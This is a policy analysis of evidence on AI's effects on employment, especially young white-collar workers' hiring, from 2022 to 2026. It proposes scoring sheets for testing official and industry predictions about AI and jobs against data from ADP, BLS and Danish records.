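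Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by about 6 percent in the whole sample. In the same data, then, AI's record looks poor on the hiring of young workers but reasonable on total employment in exposed occupations.

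Employers hired fewer young workers, but those who already had jobs mostly kept them. The share who left or were dismissed each year fell, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

By the simple comparison above, the gap widened by four points, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in the latest version of the study. The headline figures in successive versions were 13, 16 and 19 percent, an apparent rise of six points in a year, but the 13 and 16 came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Tracking the gap therefore requires recording which version of the figure is used.

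Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of conversations to test whether the kind of use matters. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly delegate tasks to Claude. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use went with about 10 percentage points less growth. Where people mainly work alongside Claude, young people's employment showed no such decline, and employment among workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. With Anthropic's more recent data, the results for working alongside Claude are mixed.

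### Interest rates, overhiring and degrees

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall in those eight months, when AI could do very little. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the slump in entry-level jobs, while other critics blamed overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic, or remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners.

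Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
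|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, which kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The gap also remains when technology firms are excluded, which weakens the overhiring argument. Education is a much more serious objection, because adjusting for it removes between half and two-thirds of the gap, and the margins of error in the last two rows include zero.

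How to interpret the adjustment depends on why graduates are struggling. If employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment correctly removes an effect that AI didn't cause. If AI is best at the kind of work graduates do, it removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second explanation, but a scorer can't yet tell how much of the 19 percent is due to AI.

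The sample of ADP customers also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap is smaller in national surveys and that the estimates which adjust for changes at each firm have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

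### Danish firms that adopted chatbots and firms that did not

Exposure ratings show which jobs AI might affect, but not which employers use it. To find out, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistical agency and surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations that include software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

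They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, they found no difference in total employment, hiring or the number of young staff.

The Danish records show the decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in America, but firms that had adopted chatbots contributed no more to it than firms that hadn't. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. It isn't conclusive, since firms without chatbots might have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people, or because they were losing business to firms that had them. The records also stop at the end of 2024, and AI systems have become much more capable since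 then.

The Danish evidence on tasks is encouraging. About 85 percent of users put the time they saved into other work. Around 8 percent had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, and 17 percent had where the employer actively promoted chatbots. The new tasks included checking AI-written text and drawing up rules for using AI. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They were too few to affect the average, and people who take up new tools early might have moved up anyway.

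### Unemployment, the mix of jobs and pay

Official reassurances usually rely on unemployment figures. SIEPR calculates that from 2022 to 2026 the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But this comparison can't detect the problem that the payroll data point to, because the government's household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job therefore doesn't appear in any of the five groups.

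Graduates' own unemployment rate is a better test. SIEPR puts it at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest rate in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked the household survey for June, July and August and found that graduates' unemployment had not jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the result. On that measure, Fink's warning has not come true. Warner's runs until 2028, but the rate would have to more than quadruple for it to be right.

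Hiring in exposed jobs can fall without a jump in graduate unemployment if young people find work elsewhere. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. Something similar happened to young American women after dial telephones arrived. It will take years to find out whether the new jobs pay as well and offer a path to advancement.

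Other trackers follow the mix of occupations. If AI were replacing clerks and programmers on a large scale, their share of employment should drop unusually fast. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured the change in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes a broadly stable labour market. EconoTimes reports that Yale's update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly judges the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. But occupational shares move slowly, so the imaginary accounting firm would barely register in them for the first year or two.

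The latest count of white-collar jobs is gloomier. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a new charity for workers affected by AI, estimated that America had 1.5 million fewer such jobs than the 2005–2019 trend implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers believe the cause is a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Counting from April 2023 probably exaggerates the fall, because that was near the end of the boom.

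Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in occupations where people used Claude heavily, relative to the others, but employment did not change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found fewer young people in work and no clear change in base pay. Edlich and Slok's result is harder to attribute to AI because the effect was largest among service workers and the lowest paid. Their wages had risen unusually fast during the staff shortages after the pandemic, so the slowdown after 2023 may just be the end of that fast growth.

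### Jobs that may appear later

Most of these studies look for lost jobs. Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses appear in statistics years before new work does, because existing firms cut staff straight away while new firms take time to find customers and hire. Personal computers went on sale to the mass market in 1977. In 1990, only 3.8 percent of American work was in kinds of job that had appeared during the 1980s. By 2000, 11.4 percent was in kinds of job that had appeared during the 1990s.

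In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. If firms adopt the same improvement over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover in about seven years. Their figures on job creation and job losses up to early 2026 show no difference between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. The model predicts this for slow adoption, but they point out that the figures would look the same if AI had no effect. The early signs of new work come from business registrations, which other studies find rising by 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI helps with starting a firm, though many registered businesses never employ anyone.

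This is a good reason to wait ten years before giving an assurance about total employment its final score. Setting that date now keeps officials from putting off the score indefinitely by saying that the new jobs are still on the way.

### Three scoring sheets

The sheets below cover the Action Plan's promise, Trump's answer about truckers and Amodei's warning. For hiring, they use the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the ADP results every month by age and exposure to AI.

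**The Action Plan: AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it.** First verdict July 2030, second July 2035.

| Component | Measure | Source | Baseline | Counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Share of AI users who put saved time into other work | A survey like the Danish one | 85 percent (Denmark, 2024) | Below 50 percent |
| Hiring | Gap in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between more and less exposed occupations | ADP dashboard and household survey | Gap in July 2025 (15 percent in ADP) | Wider in both sources |
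| Occupations | Employment in the most exposed fifth, all ages | Government survey of employers | Growth of all occupations | More than 10 percent behind |
| Wages | Median pay after inflation in the most exposed fifth | Government survey of employers | Growth of all occupations | More than 5 percent behind |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and someone who finds 10 percent too lenient can use 5 instead, as long as they choose it now. They should also keep today's exposure ratings, because anyone rating occupations in 2030 will know which ones shrank and may rate those as more exposed for that reason.

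So far the assurance is failing the hiring test in the ADP data, where the gap has grown from 15 to 19 percent, but holding on occupations. Because the administration made a claim about AI, scoring it as a failure also requires evidence that AI was responsible. The most useful evidence would be a gap that remains after adjusting for education and is widest where people hand tasks over to AI. The hiring test needs two sources partly because the government being scored also produces the official statistics. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of BLS, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report. McEntarfer is one of the three economists who wrote the SIEPR review.

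**President Trump on truckers: "Right now, they're not."** Verdict on the long-run claims June 2031.

| Component | Measure | Source | Baseline | Counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was not costing truckers jobs in June 2026 | Drivers whose employers had replaced them with driverless trucks | Company and state records | None | A documented case by that date |
| Truckers' jobs are safe (as listeners may have heard it) | Number of heavy truck drivers | Government survey of employers | 2.24 million in 2024 | A fall of more than 10 percent while freight volumes hold steady or grow |
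| The country has more jobs than people to fill them | Unemployed people per vacancy | BLS | One | More than one |

Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that trucking companies had cut 28,300 jobs since the start of Trump's second term. The cuts don't contradict the president's assurance, because very few trucks ran without drivers and a fall in freight could explain the losses. His claim about the present probably held, but it was easy to meet. To tell a freight slump from automation in 2031, the scorer will need freight figures. Comparing Texas, where driverless trucks started early, with states that have none would also help.

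In the same answer, Trump said that "the biggest problem we have is getting the people". At the start of 2026 the United States had more unemployed people than vacancies.

**Dario Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent.** Verdict May 2030.

| Component | Measure | Source | Baseline | Counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups | ADP dashboard | Level in May 2025 | A fall of less than 50 percent (held in part from 25 percent) |
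| Unemployment reaches 10–20 percent | Monthly unemployment rate | Household survey | 4.2 percent in May 2025 | Never reaches 10 percent |
| AI is the cause | Output per hour during the rise | BLS | Recent trend | Output per hour grows no faster than before |

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11 percent in the 43 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would be a little over a fifth lower in May 2030 than in November 2022, well short of the half in Amodei's warning. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in January 2026. For the warning to come true, job losses would have to accelerate sharply. Amodei expects this, so the present pace is only weak evidence against the warning.

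Under the two sheets that use the ADP data, both claims would fail across a wide range of outcomes. If young people's employment in exposed occupations were 20 percent lower in 2030, for example, the Action Plan's promise would have failed on hiring, and Amodei's warning would also have failed.

### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics allows for AI

BLS explained in its journal in February 2025 how it had taken AI into account in its employment projections for 2023–33. Its analysts lowered the projected shares of each industry's workers in occupations whose main tasks generative AI could already do, except where they expected rising demand to outweigh the time saved. They did not lower the projection for total employment.

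| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 |
|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% |
| Lawyers | +5.2% |
| All occupations | +4.0% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% |
| Insurance claims adjusters | −4.4% |
| Medical transcriptionists | −4.7% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% |

Earlier projections missed about two-thirds of the occupations that went on to shrink, partly because analysts who expected technology to have a small effect on an occupation still projected that it would grow. Now that total employment is growing more slowly, an occupation starts losing jobs after a smaller fall in its share of that total. The threshold is 3.8 percent when total employment grows by 4 percent, compared with 13 percent in the projections for 1988–2000. BLS should therefore miss fewer declines this time, though it may still underestimate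 their size, as it did with typists.

The projections also assume that firms adopt technology gradually, and they reflect what AI could do when the analysts made them. More capable AI could change the results considerably. If AI raised each software developer's output by half over the decade, customers would have to buy 77 percent more software for developer employment to grow by the projected 17.9 percent (1.5 × 1.179 = 1.77). Demand might well grow that much. But if each developer's output tripled, customers would have to buy more than three and a half times as much software as in 2023.

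Because BLS assumes near-full employment, these figures are not evidence about total jobs, but they are a useful baseline for particular occupations. If the number of customer service representatives falls by 30 percent by 2033, AI or something else will have reduced it by far more than BLS expected.

### Checking whether help reaches workers

The British government promised in January 2026 to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. The promise has a number and a date, so it will be easy to score. But some of the courses take about 20 minutes, so the government could meet the target without helping anyone who had lost a job.

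In the United States the largest new effort is private. Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US in June 2026 with more than $500 million. According to Boak, it will begin with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, connecting schools more closely with employers and exploring tax changes that would encourage firms to keep workers. Its backers include two dozen large companies and philanthropies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026). More corporate money followed in October (Allen, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*, 2026).

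The amount of money raised is a poor guide to how many workers will benefit. If training costs $10,000 a person, $500 million would train 50,000 people, or one for every 30 white-collar jobs that RAISE US counts as missing. The Boston Consulting Group thinks AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, and the fund would come to $20 for each of those jobs. Raimondo presents the programmes as experiments for Congress to copy later, so it is fairer to ask whether they work and whether anybody copies them than to expect them to reach everyone.

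A scorer can start by counting how many people apply, enrol, finish and find work in the field they trained for. The old federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports had respectable figures at each stage, yet only about nine in a hundred eligible workers ended up in a job they had trained for. The count also has to separate people who lost work from people who already had jobs, because training a partner company's staff is easier and inflates the totals.

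Finding the right people may be harder than training them. Past schemes based eligibility on the cause of a worker's layoff. If AI hurts people mostly by leaving them unhired, a graduate who has sent out 200 applications would not qualify under that test. RAISE US could instead define eligibility by age, qualification and length of job search, and publish how many people meet the definition in each state. Scorers could then calculate the share of eligible people it reached.

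To test whether the help works, the programmes would need to choose among applicants by lottery when places run out, and follow winners and losers through the states' payroll-tax records for at least four years, since trainees often earn less at first. Comparing the four states with the other 46 would be cheaper but less reliable, because the four volunteered. Several of the backers sell the technology the programmes respond to, so an outside evaluator should hold the data and publish the results whatever they are. A reasonable score sheet for RAISE US would record by June 2031 whether lottery winners earn at least 10 percent more than losers, a gain near the lower end of what the best job-training programmes have achieved, and whether Congress or any state outside the first four has paid for the same help.
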